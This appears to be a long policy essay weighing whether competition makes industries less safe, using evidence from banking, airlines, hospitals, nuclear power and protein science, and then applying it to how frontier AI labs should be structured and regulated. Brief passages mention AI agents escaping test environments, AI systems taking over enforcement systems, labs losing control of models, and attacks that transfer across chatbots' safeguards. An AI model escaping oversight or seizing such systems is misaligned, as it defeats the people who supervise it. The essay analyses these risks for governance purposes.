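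Real rescues are usually less generous to the owners. Continental's shareholders, for example, lost almost everything. The bank's lenders benefit most clearly. They get their money back, so they have less reason to charge a risky bank higher interest. The bank can then borrow cheaply for investments that careful lenders would have charged more to fund. This weakens caution more slowly than a guarantee for the owners would, but the effect lasts as long as lenders expect a rescue.

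Economists usually use these lower borrowing costs to estimate the size of the effect. In its April 2014 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund put the implicit subsidy to the most important banks in 2012 at up to $70 billion in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area. The estimates vary a lot with the method. For *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office ran 42 statistical models of bond costs. In all of them, large banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half, large banks paid more than smaller ones from 2011 to 2013. The advantage seems to be large in a crisis, when lenders think about rescues, and small or absent in calmer years.

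Banks have also paid to become too big to fail. Brewer and Jagtiani, in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight deals that took them above $100 billion in assets, a size at which investors commonly assumed the government would rescue a bank. Some of that premium could reflect other advantages of size. Even so, it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make banks safer by letting them merge, because mergers may be profitable partly because they make a rescue more likely.

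### Why the answer differs between countries

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (*Bank competition and stability*, 2013) asked why studies of different countries disagree. They measured market power with the Lerner index and stability with the Z-score. The Z-score is a bank's average profits plus its capital, both as a share of its assets, divided by how much its profits typically vary. A bank with average profits of 1 percent, capital of 9 percent and a typical variation of 0.5 percentage points has a Z-score of 20. Its profits would have to fall 20 times that variation below their average to wipe out its capital.

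On average, banks with more market power were more stable. When market power fell by one standard deviation, a measure of the ordinary spread between banks, the Z-score fell by about 20 percent, which would take the bank in the example from 20 to 16. But the three economists explain in a column for VoxEU that the strength of the relationship varies widely between countries, and that in some, banks with less market power are more stable.

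Beck and colleagues traced part of this variation to laws and institutions. Competition increases bank risk more where deposit insurance is generous, which fits Hellmann's model well, because depositors there have less reason to punish a bank that gambles. The effect is also larger where lenders share more information about borrowers. A likely reason is that private knowledge of its customers lets a bank keep some of its profits when rivals arrive, and sharing records removes that advantage.

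The same study also found that competition does more damage where the law restricts banks to fewer activities, perhaps because a bank that can only make loans has no other income when loan margins shrink. Under a hypothetical package of post-crisis reforms, the same fall in market power lowers the Z-score by 38 percent instead of 20. A rule meant to make banks safer can thus leave them more vulnerable to competition, although it may still do more good than harm overall.

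In the broadest review of the evidence, *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?*, Zigraiova and Havranek (2016) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies. They found moderate signs that journals and researchers favored some results over others, and the estimates varied systematically with how each study measured competition and stability. After correcting for both, they found little connection between the two on average. An average near zero could mean that competition had no effect, or that it made banks riskier in some countries and safer in others, as the results of Beck and colleagues suggest.

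Beck argues in the World Bank's *Bank Competition and Stability* that regulation and supervision affect the fragility of banks more than the amount of competition does. The evidence mostly supports him. A new competitor is more dangerous to a bank with little capital, fully insured depositors and an inattentive supervisor than to a bank whose owners have a lot of their own money at stake. But supervisors have to adjust when competition increases, because a capital requirement that was high enough for a profitable bank may be too low once the bank has lost its franchise value.

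## Did competition make airlines, hospitals and other hazardous industries less safe?

Carelessness at an airline, hospital or nuclear plant can kill people. Between 1978 and 2006, governments changed how firms compete in all three industries, which let economists study the effects on safety. Economists have also studied structural biology, where the stakes are much lower but scientists race to finish first.

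### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. Congress then ended these controls in stages. New airlines entered, established ones cut fares, and critics expected safety to suffer. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that price competition had had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

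The accident record doesn't support Dempsey. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no rise in accident risk after 1978. Adjusted for differences such as flight length, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period. But Congress deregulated all the airlines at once, leaving no regulated group for comparison, so accidents might have fallen even faster without deregulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also kept its power to regulate safety.

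To test whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, Rose compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981 to 1986, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This difference is about as large as the whole industry's improvement in one year.

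This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. But it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The effect was clearest among smaller airlines. For the six largest, Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely or because they could borrow in a bad year. She did not estimate how much deregulation reduced profits, so her results can't show how many accidents, if any, deregulation caused.

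A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that 133 US airlines studied from 1990 to 2007 were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. By this account, an airline is most dangerous when it has nearly met its financial target, perhaps because a small saving on safety could close the gap.

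### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

Airlines have had only two main suppliers of large passenger jets, Boeing and Airbus, since Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, which put more efficient engines on its most popular jet. Boeing was considering a new plane, but in 2011 American Airlines, one of its most loyal customers, prepared to place a large order with Airbus. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because it could deliver that plane sooner.

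The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically based on the reading of a single sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. The company had promised airlines that pilots who already flew 737s would not need expensive simulator training, which was a selling point against Airbus. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

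Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on the FAA's behalf. After investigating the crashes, the House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put pressure on the programme's costs and schedule. It also found that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that Boeing had withheld important information about the software.

So two competitors were enough for a dangerous race, as in Polborn's model. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet the prospect of such losses did not make it careful enough. A single case can't show whether a third manufacturer would have made things better or worse. Another competitor would have added to the pressure on Boeing in 2011, but it would also have given airlines another place to buy planes after the crashes. Airbus had already sold several years of production, so many of Boeing's customers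 had little choice but to wait for the MAX to return.

### Two English hospital reforms

England has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules on price. From 1991, hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) competed for annual contracts with local health authorities and some family doctors. Hospitals were supposed to charge their average cost, but buyers could bargain. Buyers could easily compare prices but not death rates, which the government did not publish until 1999.

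Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, used those newly published figures to compare about 200 hospital trusts. They measured the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days of admission and the number of rival hospitals within a 30-minute journey. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition was associated with about nine more deaths per thousand patients. The researchers call this difference, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, small.

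An important weakness of the study is that it compares different places in a single period, and places with many hospitals tend to be inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker. It adjusts for patients' age and sex and for local unemployment, but other differences may remain.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, could better separate the effect of competition from that of local conditions. Their 2003 working paper explains that the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and discouraged it after 1997. They could therefore check whether the gap between hospitals with many rivals and those with few changed with the policy. Competition was again associated with more deaths from heart attacks, but it also shortened waiting times, which buyers could see.

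In 2006, the government let patients choose their hospital, and this time it paid a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many potential rivals with those that had few, before and after the reform. Death rates fell more where competition was stronger, and costs did not rise.

This result is also open to dispute. Heart attack patients usually go wherever the ambulance takes them, so hospitals were not competing for the patients whose deaths the study counted. The finding therefore depends on the assumption that hospitals that improve their planned operations also improve their emergency care. The reform may also have worked by removing some remaining harm from the older form of competition. A critic writing for The Health Foundation argued that studies of the reform relied on dubious assumptions about hospital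 records and that the benefit was marginal at best.

### Why the terms of competition matter

A change in the pricing rule could reverse the effect of competition. Suppose, for example, that a hospital treats 1,000 patients at a cost of £4,500 each. If it spends another £100 on each patient, the better care will attract 300 more patients from its rivals.

| Price per patient | Surplus with current care | Surplus with better care |
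|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £500,000 | £520,000 |
| £4,700 | £200,000 | £130,000 |
| £4,400 | –£100,000 | –£260,000 |

Better care pays for itself at a fixed price of £5,000, but not if buyers bargain the price down to £4,700, because each new patient then brings in too little. If m is the hospital's surplus per patient before the improvement and k is the extra cost per patient of better care, the number of patients has to grow by more than k/(m − k) for better care to pay for itself. The required growth is 25 percent at the higher price and 100 percent at the lower one.

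Competition makes it easier for a hospital to attract patients by improving its care, which encourages improvement. But when prices are negotiated, competition also reduces the profit on each patient, which weakens that incentive. A fixed price removes the second effect. Whatever the price, better care attracts patients only if they or their doctors notice it.

The last row of the table shows that a fixed price can also be too low. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after patients gained more choice, hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. They think this was probably because hospitals lost money on these operations at the regulated price and so did not want to attract more patients.

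American evidence fits the same pattern. Hospitals cannot compete on price for patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. According to a study that Propper and colleagues review, competition after 1990 lowered the cost of treating Medicare patients for heart attacks and improved their outcomes.

### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of US commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices, but the new owners sold electricity in competitive wholesale markets. Some policymakers feared that these companies would ignore safety to save money.

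*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at nuclear plants that utilities sold with changes at plants they kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants also generated more electricity. Hausman's summary for a general audience, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes a little more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

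Hausman's explanation is that managers in a wholesale market have good reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor has no power to sell while it is shut down. At $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of closure costs the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor $960,000 in revenue. A regulated utility could often recover such losses from its customers.

Liability law probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the limits on liability applied to both groups of owners. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry must pay after a nuclear accident, and it has been extended seven times, according to *Nuclear Power* (2026) by AIER, a free-market think tank. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the coverage plants had to maintain at about $660 million, far less than the damage a major accident could cause.

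The study offers little evidence about such an accident, since no American reactor had one in those years. An owner who wants to keep a reactor running will fix the faults that often cause shutdowns, but has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that might happen once in ten thousand years, especially if the law limits the owner's liability. Hausman also warns that the reactors are ageing and that some may have trouble staying profitable, which would make those plants a particular safety concern if Rose's findings apply to nuclear power.

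### Scientists who race to publish

Airlines and power plants sell much the same service every day, so they gain little by being first. Structural biologists, by contrast, work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and whoever publishes a structure first gets most of the credit. A team that takes longer can produce a more accurate structure but risks another team publishing first.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this trade-off with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. The archive suits the question because it records when teams collected their data and submitted their results, and it scores each structure on objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein measured each project's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would get, based on facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many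 papers already mentioned it.

Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th percentile, an increase of about 60 percent. Teams finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, compared with an average project length of about 21 months. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average high-potential structure was worse than about three-quarters of the low-potential ones.

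Adjusting for the size and complexity of the structures, in case important proteins are harder to study, made little difference. Comparing structures from the same research leader had a larger effect. In the published estimates, it reduced the gap in quality to about half a standard deviation and the time saved to about six weeks, a difference that could be due to chance.

The best evidence that competition caused the difference comes from a group of government-funded researchers whose job was to determine a wide variety of structures. They cared less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of everyone else's. High potential did not lower the quality of their structures as much. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists in several fields thought they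 faced. Those who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

Losing a race to publish hurts scientists less than they fear. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that these races are not winner-take-all. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that the losing team's paper gets 21 percent fewer citations. iSchools, an association of information schools, describes Hill and Stein's survey of 877 structural biologists, who overestimated both the chance of losing and the harm it would do. The biologists put the chance at 27 percent, but only about 3 percent of the structures in the full archive sample belonged to an identified race. Scientists may therefore rush their work when no one is competing with them.

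Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by determining the same structures again, but it would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work, at about $120,000 a structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

### How much of this applies to AI?

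The table compares these industries and banking with frontier AI on the features that matter most for safety.

| | Accidents | Who bears the harm | Regulator | Liability | Reward for being first | Can the loss be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Rare, but well recorded | Passengers and crew | Can ground planes | Mostly insured | Small | The industry recovers, the dead do not |
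| Hospitals | Deaths are common, causes hard to see | Patients | Government sets rules and often prices | Covers some errors | Small | Often not for the patient |
| Nuclear power | Small faults common, disasters very rare | Neighbours and workers | Can shut reactors | Capped by law | Small | Land may be unusable for decades |
| Banks | Failures come in waves | Insurers, taxpayers and borrowers | Can close banks | Owners lose their stake | Small | Usually, over several years |
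| Structural biology | Poor quality is measurable | Later researchers | None | None | Moderate | Usually |
| Frontier AI | Small incidents common, no catastrophe yet | Customers and outsiders | US reviews before release are voluntary | Limited by what a lab can pay | Potentially large | A catastrophe might be permanent |

Claims about competition and AI catastrophes are hard to test because there is no accident record. Rose's data contain nearly 1,000 airline accidents, about 120 of them fatal, yet she could barely detect a 7 percent difference. If five AI labs operated for three years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a risk as high as 18 percent per lab per year.

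Smaller incidents give researchers more data, but firms don't report them all. Rose found that airlines reported only 1 to 5 percent as many incidents on international flights as would be expected on similar domestic ones, probably in part because the FAA had less information about flights abroad. An AI lab that reports more incidents than its rivals may likewise just be looking harder for them.

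The reassuring results from airlines and nuclear power do not apply to AI today. When competition increased in those industries, each had a regulator that could already stop unsafe operations. American frontier labs have no equivalent regulator that must approve each model. Caution also helps nuclear operators stay in business, because they make money by keeping a proven machine running. Labs make money by releasing new models, which caution often delays.

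Rose and Keeley both found a link between profits and caution, which applies only partly to frontier AI labs. These labs have large future profits to lose in an accident. But a bank keeps its franchise value if it does nothing new for a year, whereas a lab could lose much of its own by falling behind. The prospect of future profits can therefore make a lab both careful about accidents and impatient with delays. A lab's current losses are also a poor guide to how careful it will be, since investors may keep funding safety work as long as they expect profits later.

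The lesson from hospitals applies better to AI because it depends on what buyers can see. Companies that buy AI can compare price, speed and reliability, so competition should improve those qualities, but they can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Published test results would help less than they do in medicine, because patients avoid a dangerous hospital to protect themselves, while a dangerous model may mostly threaten people other than its buyers.

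Structural biology is the closest match to AI development because scientists in both fields gain by finishing first and lose some quality by hurrying. Hill and Stein's finding that competition lowers quality probably applies to AI, but the size of the effect they measured does not. An inaccurate protein structure costs about $120,000 to replace, while nobody can put a similar price on a catastrophe that can't be repaired. Even a much weaker tendency to rush could therefore do far more harm in AI.

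The government-funded researchers are also a useful precedent for policy. They worked in the same field as the other researchers, among just as many teams, but rushed less because their jobs did not depend on being first. This fits Gan's result that reducing the reward for speed can slow a race about as much as removing a competitor.

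## Is a concentrated industry easier to supervise?

If the United States set up a regulator that could inspect frontier labs and stop dangerous work, as the FAA can ground planes, supervising two labs would presumably be easier than supervising eight. That gives people who worry about AI a reason to leave the industry concentrated, or even to let labs merge, whether or not they accept the race models.

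### What a few large labs would make easier

Vipra and Korinek cite AI safety researchers who argue that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. An inspector has to learn how a lab trains its models, where it keeps them and who can switch off its safeguards, and much of that knowledge doesn't apply at other labs. The number of labs matters more if the regulator examines whole companies instead of single models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends for large AI developers.

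Agreements are also easier with fewer parties. Suppose the labs agree to slow down, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping its word. The chance that they all do is 90 percent with two labs and 66 percent with eight. *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately presents only the worries about a single dominant project, but even it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

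A lab with few competitors may also earn higher profits, which can pay for safety work and give the lab more to lose in a disaster. The hazard externality is also smaller for a larger lab, because a lab with half the market would bear half of any industry-wide loss of sales, while a lab with an eighth of the market would bear only an eighth. The larger lab could also pay more compensation to victims, but even a monopolist can ignore harm to people it doesn't have to compensate.

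The benefits of concentration don't always come together. Ease of inspection depends mostly on the number of labs, the safety budget on their profits, and the share of harm a lab bears on its size. Merging eight labs into two would change their number, their size and probably their profits, but a new lab adds a site to inspect without making the others smaller. Two labs with nearly identical models might undercut each other until neither made a profit, while eight specialised labs might all do well.

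High profits can also make AI more dangerous. Vipra and Korinek point out that labs with monopoly profits could afford to develop more powerful models sooner, and could use their buying power to corner the supply of chips and engineers. But a monopolist that restricted sales to keep prices high might limit the harm from widespread use.

*Horizontal and vertical integration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, favours mergers between labs because they could reduce racing. It does not favour mergers between a lab and its suppliers, because dangerous development is easier to slow if no single company controls the supply chain. For example, a government could ask a chip company to stop supplying a reckless lab, but this wouldn't work if the lab made its own chips.

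### One Western project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers the extreme case, in which the US government merges all Western AGI projects or closes all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American.

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt this would reduce racing much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could restrain several labs by regulation instead. Competing labs also have some reason to scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling American chips might extend the US lead and leave more time for a pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, and a project founded to beat China might be politically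 hard to stop.

One project would have fewer computer systems to defend and better access to government protection. It would also attract more determined spies, and might grow large enough to give them more ways in. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one author imagined three labs with 100 employees each being replaced by a national project with 1,000. A commenter replied that thieves need to break into only one lab. If they have a 33 percent chance against each of three labs, the chance of at least one theft is 70 percent, which is worse than a 50 percent chance against a single project. The author answered that security only has to be good enough, and that the government could probably provide it for two to five projects.

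Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single Western AI project would gain too much power. It would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct, less reason to sell its best models, and closer ties to the government. Congress could require it to sell access and accept outside checks, but the project might ignore those rules once it became powerful enough.

They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, but they guess that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They say this guess could be wrong if, for example, the government could secure only one project, regulation failed to restrain racing between several, or centralisation did not prompt China to speed up much. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so someone who thinks it is much higher would worry more about racing and less about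 concentrated power. They think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

One commenter compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. The commenter argued that if a single dangerous AI can cause a catastrophe, society should have as few projects as possible, even if nobody is racing. One author replied that a single good draw might save everyone, because a careful lab could learn how to make AI safe and show the others.

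Suppose each of five labs has an independent 40 percent chance of solving the problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent, but the chance that at least one fails is 99 percent. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the successful lab's method reaches the others before one of them causes a disaster. The commenter doubted that companies would hand such valuable secrets to competitors.

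Other commenters favoured a single project because the government would have only one project to stop, or because bureaucracy would slow it down. The author accepted the first point but did not want a slowdown that also made safety work less competent. In a later comment, the author had become more worried about racing and guessed that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a compromise. A single, closely monitored project would do all the pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and test the results for catastrophic risks. Several private companies would then adapt the models and sell them. Western labs would no longer race to pre-train larger models, and the project could not charge customers monopoly prices. However, labs now make much of their progress in later stages of training, so the companies adapting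 the models might race there instead. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that they don't know whether the project's power could be kept in check.

### Capture and comparison

Regulatory capture, which Stigler described, gets easier as firms get larger. Suppose a safety rule would cost the industry $1 billion a year, and a $300 million lobbying campaign would delay it by a year. A lab with half the market would save $500 million, so it would pay for the campaign by itself. A lab with an eighth of the market would save only $125 million, so it would need at least two others to share the cost, and each lab would rather let the others pay.

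Eight labs are also more likely to disagree. A lab that already followed the rule would want the regulator to impose it on the others, and might explain how they could evade it. The Civitas Institute, another think tank, likewise argues that a smaller market is more susceptible to capture.

Big companies can influence rules without having a monopoly. Vipra and Korinek describe how Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose AI models rather than the models' developers. Having more labs also wouldn't remove the danger of having a single overseer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers economies full of AI agents, warns that powerful people, or even the AI systems themselves, could take over a central enforcement system and disable it or use it as a weapon.

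Rivals also give a regulator something to compare a lab with. If OpenAI were the only lab, a regulator would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI's monitoring had to take 20 percent more computing power, or whether a better-run company could do it with 10 percent.

Economists have studied this problem in regulated monopolies. If a regulator bases a firm's price on that firm's own costs, the firm has to charge a dollar less for every dollar it saves, so it has little reason to save. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing the price on the costs of identical firms instead. Suppose three water companies each spend $100 per household, and one cuts its cost to $90. The regulator still lets it charge $100, the average cost of the other two, so it keeps the $10 it saved.

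A safety regulator could compare how quickly labs notice that an AI agent has escaped its test environment. If one lab needs an hour, a lab that needs two days can't claim that faster detection is impossible. Because this comparison requires only two labs, the regulator gains the most information from having a second lab and little from having an eighth.

With only two labs, however, the two might agree to be equally slow. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models such collusion between two firms and finds it harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel, 1999) warns that yardstick competition can also discourage useful investment. For example, a lab might not build an expensive monitoring system if it expected rivals with cheaper systems to set the standard.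 Even a perfect comparison shows only which lab is most careful, and all of them may be unsafe.

### One flaw in every copy

If most of the economy runs on one or two models, a hidden flaw in one of them can affect a huge number of people at once. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a model that estimates demand for consumer goods from gender stereotypes, which could lead manufacturers to make too much of some products and too little of others. An attacker who tampered with a model's training data could cause similarly widespread errors.

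Suppose each lab has one model, all labs are the same size, and each model has an independent 10 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw in a given year.

| | Two labs | Eight labs |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of users with a flawed model | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least half of users have one | 19% | 0.5% |
| Chance that at least one lab has a flawed model | 19% | 57% |

Eight labs are better than two if the worst harm comes from many failures at once, such as every hospital losing its software on the same day. But if one flawed model is enough to cause a catastrophe, having only two labs is better, as in the commenter's urn argument.

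The assumption that flaws are independent makes eight labs look better than they would be. Vipra and Korinek cite researchers who used Meta's openly available Llama model to develop attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Labs that use similar data and methods may well share weaknesses, so adding labs protects users less than the table suggests.

Fewer labs may also try fewer ways of making AI safe. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that a single government project could have a separate team for each line of safety research. Staff could formally dispute safety decisions, and a board of technical experts authorized by Congress could block the project from training a new model. These safeguards would preserve some variety, but the same leaders would still decide each team's funding.

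A commenter in the LessWrong discussion blamed slow progress in nuclear fusion on this kind of centralisation, since the supporters of one reactor design won most of the government funding for decades. Another replied that the necessary magnets and materials did not exist yet. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from this example how much variety AI safety research needs.

### Labs that the inspectors can't enter

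Even if only two American labs remained, the regulator would have to worry about other developers. If it held back a dangerous American model for a year, people might be able to download a similar open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, after about four months.

How much inspection helps depends on the danger. If a new model can find weaknesses in widely used software, inspection may give software companies only a few months to fix them. Inspectors could do more about the risk that a lab loses control of its most advanced model, as long as the labs they can inspect stay ahead. They could also keep protecting the customers of American labs from faulty products, whatever foreign labs did.

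Foreign labs reduce the benefit of concentration, especially for agreements. If a slowdown also needed the cooperation of four foreign labs, each with the same 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that every lab complied would be 74 percent with two American labs and 54 percent with eight. Having fewer American labs would still help, but the agreement would be unreliable even with two.

When a commenter asked why there shouldn't be one global project, a co-author of the essay thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, because the US government can regulate its own companies but not China's. The other main reply was that the two countries were very unlikely to agree.

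### Inspecting two labs and inspecting eight

Suppose two equally large labs need 100 inspectors between them. If a court split each into four, how many inspectors would the eight smaller labs need?

Bank supervision offers a rough guide. Slides from the New York Fed estimate that the hours supervisors spend on a bank rise with its assets to the power of 0.62, so a bank twice as large takes about 54 percent more hours. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, puts the increase at 62 percent, apparently by treating the exponent as a percentage. By either figure, supervising one large bank takes fewer hours than supervising two banks half its size.

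If the formula applied to AI, each of the eight labs would need about 21 inspectors, or 169 in all. If six new labs of the same size joined the original two instead, the regulator would need 400 inspectors.

| | Two large labs | Eight labs, each a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors needed | 100 | 169 |
| Inspectors per lab with a staff of 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Share of customers who lose service if the regulator closes one lab | 50% | 12.5% |
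| Increase in demand at each remaining lab | 100% | 14% |

Concentration makes inspection easier, but it saves little money by the industry's standards. If an inspector cost $500,000 a year, 69 more inspectors would cost about $35 million, or 3.5 percent of Goldstein and Salib's estimate of what it cost to train GPT-5. A levy on the labs could easily cover that. It might be harder to find 69 more people who understand frontier AI and would rather work for the government than for a lab.

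If the regulator couldn't hire enough examiners, it would matter more which developers it chose to focus on. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) found in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* that supervision significantly affects how risky banks are, and that average risk across all banks rose when supervisors shifted their attention to larger banks after 2008. An AI regulator that spent most of its time on two giants could likewise miss trouble at smaller developers.

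How well firms are managed may affect supervisors' workload more than how many firms there are. The New York Fed estimates that a bank with the worst of five supervisory ratings takes about 3.6 times as many supervisory hours as a bank of the same size with the best rating. A bank with the best rating would have to be eight times as large to need that many hours. By analogy, merging a careless lab with a careful one could save inspectors a lot of work if the careful managers took charge, but could add more work than it saved if the careless ones did.

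A regulator that finds a serious fault must be willing to act on it, which is harder when there are only two labs. If it closed one, half the industry's customers would lose their service, and the other lab would need to double its capacity to take them all. A regulator would hesitate to cause that much disruption, and the lab would know it. This resembles the case of banks that are too big to fail, except that the regulator would be protecting the firm's customers rather than its creditors.

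A narrower penalty, such as stopping a lab from training its next model, can avoid much of this because customers could keep using the current one. It is also more useful against dangers that first appear at the frontier. But a government that relied on its two labs to stay ahead of China might be reluctant to stop either. With eight labs, it could stop one while the other seven kept working.

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. The same order would have been much harder to give if half the country's hospitals and banks had depended on Fable 5 and the only other lab had no computing power to spare.

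## Would breaking up AI firms spread power?

Many people who want to restructure the AI industry worry less about accidents than about power concentration, which means economic, political or coercive power in so few hands that others cannot check it. A lab that half of a country's hospitals depended on, for example, would be powerful even if its models never caused an accident.

Antitrust law can limit some kinds of power much more than others. Market power is control over prices and over who can use chips, cloud computing and models. Political power is influence over elections, laws and regulators. Coercive power is the ability to force people to obey, for example by disabling their computer networks. A small lab with few customers and an exceptionally good hacking model would have coercive power but almost no market power.

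### Control over prices and access

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments should regulate the structure of the AI industry as well as its products. They belong to an antimonopoly school of lawyers and campaigners who think concentrated industries endanger both democracy and consumers. Its members support antitrust suits, but they also want rules like those governments have long applied to railways and electricity companies.

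Some of the conduct that worries Narechania and Sitaraman has already happened. During a chip shortage, TSMC gave Apple priority over other customers. Microsoft threatened to cut off search engines that used its search data to train their own AI models. Several software firms have accused Amazon's cloud business of copying their products. Investors may avoid start-ups that a large firm could copy or drive out of business.

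Antitrust law deals with market power more directly than with the other two kinds, but American courts have narrowed it. Suppose a cloud company charges rival labs $8 for the computing power to serve one customer for a month, and sells its own AI model for $9 a month. A rival with $2 of other costs would lose $1 per customer each month if it matched that price. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint against AT&T because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals. A firm that sells below cost to ruin a competitor is also hard to sue, because the plaintiff must show that the firm could later recover its losses.

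Narechania and Sitaraman therefore prefer rules that apply before anyone proves an abuse. One is vertical separation, which bars a firm at one stage of the supply chain from owning a firm at another. Others would require cloud companies to treat customers equally and make it easier for them to switch providers. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, goes further on ownership in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023). It wants the largest platforms to give up their cloud businesses and governments to regulate cloud computing as a public utility. It would also reverse some of the platforms' investments in AI developers.

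Neither proposal focuses on splitting up a frontier lab. If Amazon had to sell its cloud business, for example, the number of labs would at first stay the same. The race models are therefore a weaker objection to the antimonopoly programme than to a simple break-up, although cheaper and fairer access to computing power could later help new labs enter.

### Why not just regulate the models?

Narechania and Sitaraman accept that governments should regulate what AI models do, but they think market concentration causes some of the harm. A company whose cancer-detection software has no rivals, for instance, has less reason to improve its accuracy. They also argue that rules may work best earlier in the supply chain. If training data is biased, a regulator might do better to inspect the companies that collect it than to test every application that uses it.

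They do not claim that competition would reliably cure bias, and it probably wouldn't in many cases. A hospital has good reason to switch from software that misses tumours. But when facial recognition software misidentifies someone, that person suffers more than the police department that bought it, so the department may be slow to switch. Buyers likewise have little reason to avoid a model that mainly endangers other people.

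The AI Now Institute, a research group, is more suspicious of testing. Its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*, by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, warned that audits can strengthen the industry's position and distract from structural reform. This concern applies to the White House Accord, which lets signatories choose their own auditors. But a government can require independent audits and restructure an industry at the same time.

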